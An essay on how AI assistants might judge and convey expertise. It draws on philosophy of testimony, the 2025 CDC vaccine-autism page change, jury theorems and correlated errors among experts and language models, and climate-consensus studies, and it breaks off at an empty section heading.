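# How AI assistants should judge and convey who counts as an expert

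## The problem of choosing between experts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini draw on what people have written to answer questions about subjects such as medicine, law and science. People who write as experts disagree on many of these questions, so an assistant that gives a definite answer favours some of them over others. Philosophers have long asked how a person who does not know a subject can tell who does. Researchers have recently begun to measure which sources language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) rely on. Both lines of work bear on when a source deserves an assistant's trust and how the assistant can tell the user how much trust it deserves.

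Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether stem cells help with autism. A clinic in Scottsdale, Arizona, advertised that stem cell therapy "can lead to improvement in cognitive ability, behaviors, and sociability". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quoted this claim in a warning letter, *Innate Healthcare Institute* (2025), which told the clinic that its product, made from umbilical cord tissue, had no approved licence. The FDA grants such licences only for products shown to be safe, pure and potent. Its notice to patients, *Important Patient and Consumer Information About Regenerative Medicine Therapies*, says the agency has approved no treatment of this class for autism. India's health ministry has confined stem cell therapy for autism to approved clinical trials, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, led a study in which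 nearly a quarter of the links that chatbots gave for such questions led to businesses selling treatments. He takes a milder view in Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), saying that the field has legitimate science and a lot of hype, and that much more research is needed before anyone can confirm a benefit.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. The clinic makes a claim about what the treatment does. The regulators address what a seller may legally offer and what has been shown so far, and an unlicensed treatment could still turn out to work. Snyder describes the state of the research. A good reply to the parent has to distinguish these claims and judge how far to trust the clinic.

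### What an expert is

In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) defined expertise in terms of truth. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs, because being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not enough, though Goldman conceded that nobody can say exactly how many are required. Finally, the expert must have the skill to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly.

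That is expertise in the objective sense. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later survey of the same problem, gives the example of the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. Someone can also be an expert without being recognised as one. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, points out that the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was already a mathematician before any institution recognised him as one. At that time, a layperson had little reason to think so.

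Goldman also distinguished between a field's primary and secondary questions, which matters a good deal for assistants. Primary questions include whether stem cells improve the symptoms of autism. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, such as which trials exist, how well they were run, and who finds them convincing. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both kinds of question, while an expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and the debate but may still be wrong about the primary questions.

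In the strong sense of "expert", if two well-read specialists hold opposite views on most of the primary questions, one of them is largely wrong and so is no expert. An outsider cannot know which one until someone settles the dispute. The philosopher John Hardwig had avoided this problem in an earlier paper by tying expertise to sustained and systematic inquiry, which makes true views more likely without guaranteeing them. Grundmann's objection to Goldman's wording is that a simple count of errors can favour someone who has never thought about the subject. That person has hardly any false beliefs about it, while a working specialist commits to hundreds of claims and gets some of them wrong. Grundmann would instead require the ability to form many beliefs reliably.

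### Blind trust and five kinds of evidence

None of these definitions helps the parent decide whom to believe, because the parent cannot check whose beliefs are true. Goldman called this the novice/expert problem, the question of how someone who cannot judge a subject directly can be justified in trusting one claimed expert over another. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks if anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

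Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, may lack the talent ever to do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence or perhaps even understand it. Hardwig admitted that he could follow studies of how mass media affect voters but was not competent to assess them, and that he could not read the mathematics behind relativity at all. He argued that laypeople who tried to think everything through alone would do worse, because they would end up with crude and untested opinions. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

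In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this kind of trust "blind", though Goldman notes that he first wrote "at least partially blind" and later dropped the qualifier. If the word is right, the parent has a problem, because blind trust offers no way to choose between two people who both claim it. Hardwig did allow a layperson to refuse to defer for reasons to do with the expert personally, for instance because the expert has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. A layperson can also ask some experts to rank others, but must then trust the experts who do the ranking. Where the best experts disagree, Hardwig granted that the layperson has no method left, and must either suspend belief or form one on a non-rational basis.

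Goldman thought this too pessimistic. A novice who lacks the expert's own reasons may still have reasons for thinking that one expert's are better than the other's. Goldman listed five places to look for them:

- The arguments the experts give. In a debate, one specialist may answer every point the opponent raises while the opponent leaves objections standing. A listener who cannot judge the points can still take this as a sign of who knows more.
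- The agreement of other experts. The parent might learn that nearly all other specialists in autism side with the doctor who advises against the clinic, though this means less if they simply copied their opinion from one another.
- Appraisals by people who know the field, including formal credentials. A medical degree shows that examiners once found its holder competent.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies paid for.
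- Track record. An astronomer names the date of an eclipse years ahead, and on the day anyone in the street can look up and see whether the astronomer was right.

Some of these are much easier for the parent to use than others. The clinic sells the treatment, so its interest is plain, and Goldman observed that novices can often find out about interests when they can't get other information. Credentials are harder to use. The FDA addressed its letter to the clinic's founder and chief medical officer, who has four sets of letters after the name (NMD, DAASCP, MSc, MSAc), and a parent would need to know who awards each of them and for what. Polished arguments can also mislead, since Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

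Track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence, is also the easiest to fake. The clinic's website carried a statement that stem cell therapy had "really helped our son". Goldman's test for a repair or a cure was whether the system recovers faster than untreated systems do, and one family's story includes no untreated child for comparison. The parent needs a controlled trial for that, and must again rely on experts to judge whether the trial was a good one. Goldman's own verdict was "decidedly mixed". He thought novices can sometimes find good grounds for trust but often cannot.

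### How an assistant produces an answer with sources

Many parents will now hand this work to an AI assistant. The assistant often gives a retrieval-augmented answer, which the model writes from documents it fetched for the question and from what it learned in training. Designs differ between companies, but the usual sequence is as follows.

Before the parent asks anything, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then adjust it further, partly using people's ratings of its answers. This training produces a very large set of numbers rather than a library of sources, so the model may output the claim that stem cell treatment for autism is unproven without any record of where that claim came from. When the parent's question arrives, the system either answers from training alone or turns the question into one or more search queries. The wording of a query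 matters because "stem cell therapy autism benefits" and "stem cell therapy autism controlled trial" will bring up different pages.

A search engine then ranks the pages it finds. It may use how closely a page matches the query, how many other sites link to it and how recent it is, and anyone with something to sell can write pages to fit these criteria. The system opens a few of the top results and passes text from them to the model, often only excerpts, so a caveat further down the page can be left out. The model writes its answer from this text and its training. It doesn't weigh the evidence for and against in a separate step unless the designers build one. The links beside the sentences come last. A link gives the reader somewhere to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence, let alone that the page is right.

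An assistant judges expertise at three points in this sequence, whether or not anyone designed it to. One is the search, where the query and the ranking determine whose work the model is given. If a careful review doesn't appear in the results, it can influence the answer only through whatever the model retained from training.

The model also has to weigh sources when the ones it fetches disagree with each other or with what it learned. It may respond to credibility signals, which are features of a source that people or programs take as signs of reliability, such as a title, a journal's name, a citation count, or a scientific tone. Some of these signals are real but easy to misread. For example, the FDA warns that a product's appearance in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US database of clinical trials, does not mean that anyone may legally market it. A parent or a model could easily mistake such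 a listing for official approval.

An assistant that finds the right pages and weighs them sensibly can still describe them badly. It might write that "experts are divided" about stem cells and autism, which would treat a clinic's sales page as equal to a national regulator. Fileva distinguishes expert knowledge from expert opinion, and argues that when specialists disagree, laypeople should assume that each of them has at best an opinion. Laypeople should also ask whether the advice contains anything from outside the specialist's field. Epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020 were also weighing jobs and loneliness against infections, and their training gave them no special authority over that tradeoff. Whether a family should spend its savings on an unproven treatment is likewise only partly a medical question, so a description of the doctors' views should show which parts of their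 advice are medical.

### Where an assistant differs from a novice

Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on. An assistant's training covered much of the published literature, often including the papers under dispute, which puts it somewhat closer to what Goldman called the expert/expert problem, in which one specialist appraises another. Scientists can do this by comparing a colleague's claims with their own views on the subject, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. An assistant can do something similar with a clinic's claims. But its views come from the writing of the same people it is supposed to judge, so if sellers have written more about a treatment than researchers have, those views may already be skewed.

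A parent who trusts the wrong adviser harms one family, but an assistant with a faulty way of choosing sources can repeat the mistake to very many people. Those people may then be reassured to find that they all agree, although they have in effect consulted a single source.

The assistant's own expertise is also in question. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can answer almost any mathematical question correctly by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Grundmann argues that Max is not an expert, because no one who relies solely on testimony is. An assistant that only passes on what it has retrieved seems to be in Max's position. One that checks a trial's statistics or works out a proof is doing part of the expert's job, so its expertise probably varies from question to question. On the literature about autism treatments, it may well come close to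 being an expert in Goldman's weak sense. But the parent cannot easily tell whether it does, and so is a novice about the assistant too. Under an extended version of Hardwig's formula, the parent needs good reasons to believe that the assistant has good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons. Goldman closed the 2001 paper by asking what kinds of "communicational intermediaries" might turn blind trust into justified belief. An assistant could be one, or the parent could simply end up trusting it blindly as well.

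There are four main views on how an AI assistant should choose between experts. The first is that it should trust institutions and credentials, because universities, regulators and professional bodies have examined people whom outsiders cannot. The second is that it should follow the majority of experts, because many competent people who reached their opinions separately are unlikely to share the same mistake. The third is that it should judge the evidence and the experts' track records directly, and give less weight to credentials and majorities. The fourth is that it should explain who holds which position and why, and let the user decide.

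## The case for trusting institutions and credentials

The main reason to rely on institutions is that universities, licensing boards and journals have people who know a subject judge others who claim to know it. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero is sceptical of most ways of choosing between experts whose interests differ from those of the people they advise. Guerrero still grants that exams, licences and peer review do much to separate experts from everyone else.

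Institutions can also hold people to account. A board can take away a licence, a journal can retract a paper, and a court can stop an agency that breaks the law. Someone who posts medical advice anonymously risks very little by being wrong.

Credentials are also quick to check. An assistant can look up a doctor's licence in seconds, while judging the evidence on stem cells would mean reading the trials. Other easily checked signals are less reliable. People also go by manner, dress and vocabulary, and Guerrero grants that these are enough to rule out a doctor who operates behind a dumpster, but salespeople know how to exploit such cues. Fluent scientific prose is weaker evidence of knowledge than it used to be, now that anyone can have a language model write it.

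### Anderson's criteria for laypeople

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argued that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can work out whom to trust on a subject such as climate change. Anderson assumed that people would look no further than the first few results of a simple Google search and the prominent links on those pages. They would then assess a speaker's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. For expertise, Anderson ranked people from lowest to highest:

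1. laypeople
2. people with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied field
3. scientists with a PhD in another field
4. scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as a statistician who checks a study's statistics
5. scientists with a PhD in the field
6. scientists who regularly publish in the field's peer-reviewed journals
7. scientists whose findings other researchers in the field build on
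8. leaders of the field, who may have won its major prizes or run its professional societies

The weight a speaker deserves rises all the way up, and most steeply over the top three levels.

Taking money from someone with a stake in the answer, faking data, using statistics selectively and misrepresenting opponents all count against a speaker's honesty. Epistemic responsibility means being accountable to other people who know the subject, so someone who hides data, or goes to the press before going to other experts, is not being responsible.

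Anderson used the term "dialogic irrationality" for repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In Anderson's example, a denier of evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them that runs from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still notice that the denier ignored the answer. If the denier had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener would have no such complaint, even though the reply is false.

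Suppose the parent finds three people with views on stem cells and autism. The first is a specialist who runs trials of the treatment and publishes the results, and so is at level six or higher. The second is a chemist with a Nobel Prize who praises the treatment on a podcast. The chemist is at the top level in chemistry but only at level three on autism, and was less responsible for taking the claim to a podcast before taking it to specialists. The third is a physician whom a clinic pays to speak for it. The physician may know more about autism than the chemist does, but has a clear conflict of interest. If the physician keeps quoting grateful families after researchers have asked for a comparison with untreated children, that is also irresponsible in Anderson's sense.

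The specialist ranks highest, although holding a patent on the treatment or refusing to share trial data would change that. Anderson gave no rule for combining the three assessments, so a parent choosing between the chemist and the physician would have no clear answer.

### What specialists learn from each other

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans gave another reason to trust insiders in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as its practitioners do without being able to do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, he and one of these physicists answered the same questions, and nine others in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not, and two picked Collins.

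People acquire both kinds of expertise by spending time with specialists. Reading the literature is not enough, because a published paper doesn't show whether the field takes it seriously. Collins's example is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, reported a link between signals in his detectors and bursts of gamma rays. It appeared in a scientific journal and looked like any other physics paper, but specialists ignored it because they had stopped believing Weber's results years before. An outsider reading it could not have known this. Similarly, in 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned the safety of the HIV drug AZT and pointed to a large scientific literature on its dangers. The literature existed, but HIV specialists no longer thought it counted against using the drug.

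An assistant has read far more than Mbeki, but like him it knows a field only through reading. It can pick up some of the field's opinions from reviews and published criticism, but researchers often dismiss a bad paper in conversation and never write down their reasons. An assistant therefore has good reason to rely on reviews by professional bodies, whose members know which papers to leave out.

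### Newsrooms and search engines

Journalists already choose sources in much this way. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025) describes reporters' informal mental ranking of sources, often with university researchers at the top and think tanks lower down. It also describes a circular effect, in which experts gain authority when the news quotes them and news outlets gain authority by quoting experts. An assistant that keeps naming the same institutions could have the same effect.

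Google pays thousands of people, called search quality raters, to score pages. It uses the scores to check whether its search results are improving, and a low score does not by itself lower a page's position in those results. The September 2025 edition of Google's guidelines asks raters to consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Experience means first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review. Expertise means skill or training. An authoritative site is the one people go to for a subject, such as a government's passport office for passports. Trust matters most, and raters must give an untrustworthy page a low score however expert its author seems. The standards are higher for topics that could harm someone's health, finances or safety, where raters also look for agreement with well-established expert opinion.

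Under Google's rules for raters, a parent's account of raising an autistic child could score well for experience, while the same parent's advice on stem cells would not. Google also tells raters to look up what independent sources think of a site instead of relying on the site's own claims. This is sensible, but it mostly measures reputation, so someone who is regarded as an expert but has no real knowledge could still score well.

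### Credentials outside their field

A credential is evidence of competence in one field, but its holder may have opinions about many others. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, but controlled trials did not support this. Trespassers are hard to spot because their credentials are real and they know how scientists argue, and they are even harder to spot when the fields are close. Guerrero warns that someone can pass off a credential in one subject as a credential in another when outsiders can't tell the two apart.

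The obvious reply is to match the credential to the question, as in Anderson's ranking. An assistant can do this more easily than a parent, since it can look up what a person has published. But many questions, like the one about lockdowns, belong to several fields. An assistant can split these up and look for the right credential for each part.

This sometimes makes an outsider the right person to ask. US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. once used a minor result from a large Danish study to suggest that vaccines might cause autism. According to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris objected to picking one little table out of pages of them and ignoring the rest. Morris did not need to be an autism researcher to make this point, because it is about statistics.

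### Experts with interests of their own

Guerrero's main objection is that a credential is weak evidence of honesty. A layperson may need to know whether someone is an expert, whether they know more than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular statement they make is likely to be true. Credentials help with the first question and sometimes the second, but very little with sincerity, since a well-qualified expert can mislead people more effectively than an amateur.

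The usual remedy is to make experts disclose their interests, but Guerrero thinks people expect too much of it. Patients already know that surgeons earn money from surgery, and because this is true of every surgeon, disclosure gives a patient no reason to prefer one over another. Institutions have interests too. Universities gain from graduating students, and professional bodies find it hard to expel their own members. Some industries have set up "peer-reviewed" journals to support the conclusions they prefer. A regulator can end up serving the companies or politicians it is supposed to check, which political scientists call capture.

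One reply is to look for agreement among institutions with different incentives. A drug's manufacturer gains if doctors prescribe it, while an insurer has to pay for it. If both accept that the drug works, money is unlikely to explain their agreement. Guerrero accepts this reasoning only where the experts' incentives actually differ.

Another reply is to give experts a stake in being right. Guerrero recalls the Chinese officials responsible for preparing an airline's computers for the year 2000, who were in the air when the new year began. But this works only when laypeople can see whether the expert succeeded, as they can with an aeroplane but often can't with a medical treatment. Guerrero remains pessimistic about most other cases, and the objection seems right here. A good credential can show that someone is competent, but an assistant needs other evidence before vouching for their honesty.

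### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The hardest case for this view is an official body that departs from the evidence. Until 19 November 2025, the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. That day it replaced the page, calling the old statement "not an evidence-based claim" and arguing that research had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. The CDC also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting such a link.

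A subheading still read "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the phrase had stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a physician and Republican senator whose vote Kennedy had needed to become health secretary. KFF Health News reported that Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, had personally ordered the change, and that nobody had consulted the CDC's own developmental disability group.

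Andrew Nixon, the spokesman for Kennedy's department, defended the new wording by telling CBS News that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations". This is literally true, because no study can prove that something never happens, and FactCheck.org acknowledged that researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately. But no vaccine or food could meet that standard. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that one might as well advise pregnant women to stop driving because nobody has proved that driving doesn't cause autism.

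Medical societies, including the American Medical Association, rejected the change to the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that since 1998 independent researchers in seven countries had carried out more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people and found no link. A group of autism and disability organisations called the new wording false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025).

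An assistant that simply trusted the CDC would have reassured a parent about vaccines and autism on 18 November and worried the same parent two days later, although the research had not changed. Its answer would also have depended on which CDC page it used, because the Washington Times (2025) found the statement that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism" still on another page.

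Anderson's criteria are a better guide here than the agency's name. The CDC cited two supplementary results from a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines and passed over its main finding, that there was no association with autism among 1.2 million children. The editor of the journal that published the study had already explained that its secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons, so some would look significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 would, even if aluminium had no effect. The CDC was selecting data and repeating a claim after an expert had answered it, and Anderson lists both as warning signs. A parent could learn this from a news report without knowing any epidemiology.

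Nobody seems to have published a test of how assistants handled the changed CDC page. The closest study is *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), which showed several language models a claim that preservatives in vaccines cause autism by disrupting brain development. It kept the claim's wording the same but varied the authority and evidence behind it, in 16 combinations. The responses of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed on the group of topics that included this claim, apart from mild shifts when both authority and evidence were high. This is somewhat reassuring, but the claim was much cruder than the CDC's. A model that rejects it might still repeat that studies "have not ruled out" a link, especially since experiments have found that models tend to favour government sources.

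In an undated exchange in *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of social media conversations with the assistant Grok, someone asks whether the CDC is reliable. Grok replies that the agency has a strong track record but "is not flawless", and mentions its poor communication during the pandemic. That fairly summarizes the CDC's general reputation, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to believe this particular page.

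The CDC's last reported change to the page came in July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to support the president's nominee to lead the agency. It added that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and Cassidy called this a "sign of good faith", according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*. The CDC also removed its reference to Cassidy but kept the sentence saying that studies have not ruled out a link. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, reported that the page still described the old claim as not evidence-based. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that the page also still cited a 2010 hepatitis B vaccine study that the publisher had retracted in May. In August, President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines.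 Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that Kennedy's own research project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link.

Defenders of institutions can reply that the CDC earned its reputation through its scientists, and that Kennedy bypassed them. On this view, an assistant should trust the agency's usual process and become more cautious when someone reportedly skips it. They can also point out that other institutions pushed back. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued over separate changes to the childhood vaccine schedule, and a federal court blocked those changes in March 2026 (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The government has appealed. Institutions can hold each other accountable, but they do it slowly, and parents were asking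 questions in the meantime.

A faster check is to compare health agencies across countries. Anders Hviid, who heads epidemiology research at Denmark's Statens Serum Institut and worked on the aluminium study, told FactCheck.org that the CDC had reversed the burden of proof. Kennedy has no authority over Danish scientists or over health agencies outside the United States. When one country's agency changes its position and the others don't, an assistant should tell the user and look for new evidence that could explain the change. The comparison is less useful if the other agencies have only copied one another.

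Trusting institutions also works better for facts than for recommendations. In January 2026 the CDC changed its childhood vaccine schedule to resemble Denmark's, which has fewer vaccines. According to Techdirt, a Danish official responded that Denmark has free healthcare for everyone and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. Two countries can therefore recommend different vaccines even if they agree about what each vaccine does.

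## The case for following the majority of experts

Comparing one country's health agency with its counterparts abroad is already a way of counting experts. People who favour following the majority think an assistant should do this as a rule.

The argument comes from probability. Suppose the parent thinks a treatment is as likely to work as not, and asks a doctor who gets such questions right 70% of the time. The doctor says it doesn't work. A doctor this good would say so in 70% of the cases where a treatment is useless and in 30% of the cases where it works, so the answer multiplies the odds that the treatment is useless by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Two more doctors, equally good, look into the question separately and agree. Each of them multiplies the odds again:

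(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 equal a probability of 12.7/13.7, or about 93%, so the doctors' agreement is especially reliable even though no single doctor is.

Each doctor who disagrees divides the odds by 2.3, cancelling out one who agrees. A two-to-one split therefore leaves the parent 70% confident, the same as after hearing a single doctor. By the same arithmetic, 53 doctors against 50 are as strong evidence as three against none. This is hard to believe, but a split that close would be very unlikely among independent doctors who were each right 70% of the time, so a sensible listener would suspect that one of these assumptions was false.

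The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. With voters who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. (The 78% is lower than the 93% above because it includes the votes that split two to one.)

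### Gurus, rumours and copied answers

Goldman doubted that numbers deserve this much weight. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers agree. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when another person repeats it without checking it.

He put the point in terms of likelihoods. Call the claim H, and suppose a first expert, X, believes it. Learning that a second expert, Y, believes it too multiplies the odds of H by

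P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a slavish follower both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change for someone who accepts 80% of what the guru says, true or false, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. A person's opinion is further evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to hold it had the claim been false. If a colleague agrees with the first doctor 90% of the time when that doctor is right and 60% of the time when the doctor is wrong, the colleague's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. That raises the parent's confidence from 70% to 78%, while a fully independent second doctor would have raised it to 84%.

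Experts can earn this extra weight by running their own experiment, or by listening to a colleague's reasons and looking for holes in them. Goldman thought laypeople could often presume some independence among scientists, who are supposed to criticise one another, and that numbers might settle a question when almost everyone is on one side. When the sides are closer, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumed creationists depend more on their leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that listeners could presume independence until they had a reason not to. Goldman replied that two people in one field very often share an influence, such as a third expert they both admire.

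The most immediate danger for an assistant is a rumour repeated by many outlets. A search may return ten articles about a stem cell treatment that all rewrite one press release, and the assistant should count them as one source.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argued that Goldman's principle is not always true and gave a qualified defence of following the majority. Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retells Coady's example of people who rely on a weather forecaster. These people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, and if so, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is good.

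For example, suppose the parent thinks a specialist is equally likely to be excellent, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. The parent should then be 70% confident in the specialist's opinion. A nurse who knows nothing about the treatment, but can always spot excellent specialists, adopts this one's opinion without looking at the evidence. The parent can now be 90% confident. Goldman's formula gives the same answer, because a specialist whose claim is true is more likely to be excellent, and so to have the nurse's support. The calculation holds even though Coady seems right that deferring to someone is different from parroting them. More nurses with the same skill, even a thousand, would not raise the parent's confidence any further.

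Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would know which colleagues to trust.

Barnett's test in *Belief Dependence*, which covers both the guru and the nurse, is whether the listener could have predicted the agreement. If a student watches Chad copy Beth's exam answer, the student can predict that the two will agree, so Chad's answer adds no evidence. Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. If Dawn says a certain chicken is female and the millions say it is male, a listener should think the two equally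 likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of a single method.

### How many independent experts a crowd is worth

Real experts usually fall somewhere between the guru's followers and complete strangers. They trained on the same textbooks and read the same journals. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one expert's mistakes say nothing about another's and 1 if they all make the same mistakes. When the average correlation is r, a group of n experts counts as roughly

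n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 100 experts and r = 0.3, that is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Recruiting more of them hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand members with a correlation of only 0.1, who count as about ten.

The formula describes how much a group's vote share varies by chance, but it doesn't directly give the probability that the majority is right, which depends on how the correlation arises. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading advice from language models, calculates this probability for three voters under one common statistical model. If each voter is right 70% of the time and r is 0.3, the majority is right 73% of the time, compared with 78% if the voters were independent. Under the same model, agreement among all three experts raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about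 83%, compared with 93% if they were independent.

Very large groups have a different problem. *Odds Law* includes a proof that, as a group grows, its error rate settles at the share of questions on which something its members have in common misleads most of them. If the published trials mislead most specialists on one question in twenty, a majority vote will be wrong about 5% of the time however many specialists take part. This can happen even if the specialists never talk to each other, because they read the same trials. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea of infallible crowds untenable. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

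Measuring r takes many questions with known answers, so it is hard to do for human specialists but easy for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Models from different companies shared almost as many mistakes as models from the same one. Kohli estimated that ten people answering such questions would count as four to six independent voters.

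A parent who checks one assistant's answer against another's learns less than they might think. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Asking the same assistant repeatedly tells the parent even less. In *Unanimously Bullish*, three calls to one model had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

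### Rating papers

To follow a majority, an assistant first has to find out what the majority thinks. Researchers have tried hardest to measure this for climate change, mainly by reading papers.

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the topics "global climate change" or "global warming". Of these, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain, and 66.4% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed the view that humans are the cause.

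That last figure became famous, but it depends on how abstracts that take no position are counted. Agreement is 33% if they are included in the total and 99% if they are counted as agreeing. Leaving them out seems the most reasonable choice, since someone writing about coral has little reason to say what is warming the sea. Cook and colleagues also checked this choice by asking authors to rate their own full papers. The share with no position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming, almost the same as before.

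The economist Richard Tol disputed the method and got a slightly lower figure, but agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports the claim. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues answered in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* that Tol had made a basic calculation error, which created about 300 nonexistent papers rejecting the claim.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) repeated the exercise with newer papers. In a random sample of 3,000 papers from a set of 88,125, they found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. Because a random sample could easily miss a small minority, they also searched the whole set for words that sceptics tend to use and found 28 sceptical papers. They concluded that more than 99% of publications agree with the consensus.

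Critics again objected to the denominator. In a critique that an Italian site reposted as *Riesame del consenso sul cambiamento climatico* (2023), they argued that 99% is only an upper limit, because Lynas and colleagues had counted neutral papers as agreeing. They also found that different raters had scored the same paper very differently. But their own recount doesn't change the figure much. Of the 896 sampled papers that took a position, 892 (99.5%) agreed.

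The critics' better objection is about what counted as agreement. Lynas and colleagues included papers that stated humans are the main cause of warming and papers that merely treated human-caused climate change as a known fact. Someone could accept that humans are changing the climate and still think that natural causes matter more. An assistant summarising the abstract of such a study could easily write "99% of scientists say humans cause most of the warming", which mistakes a share of papers for a share of scientists and makes the claim stronger.

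### Asking scientists

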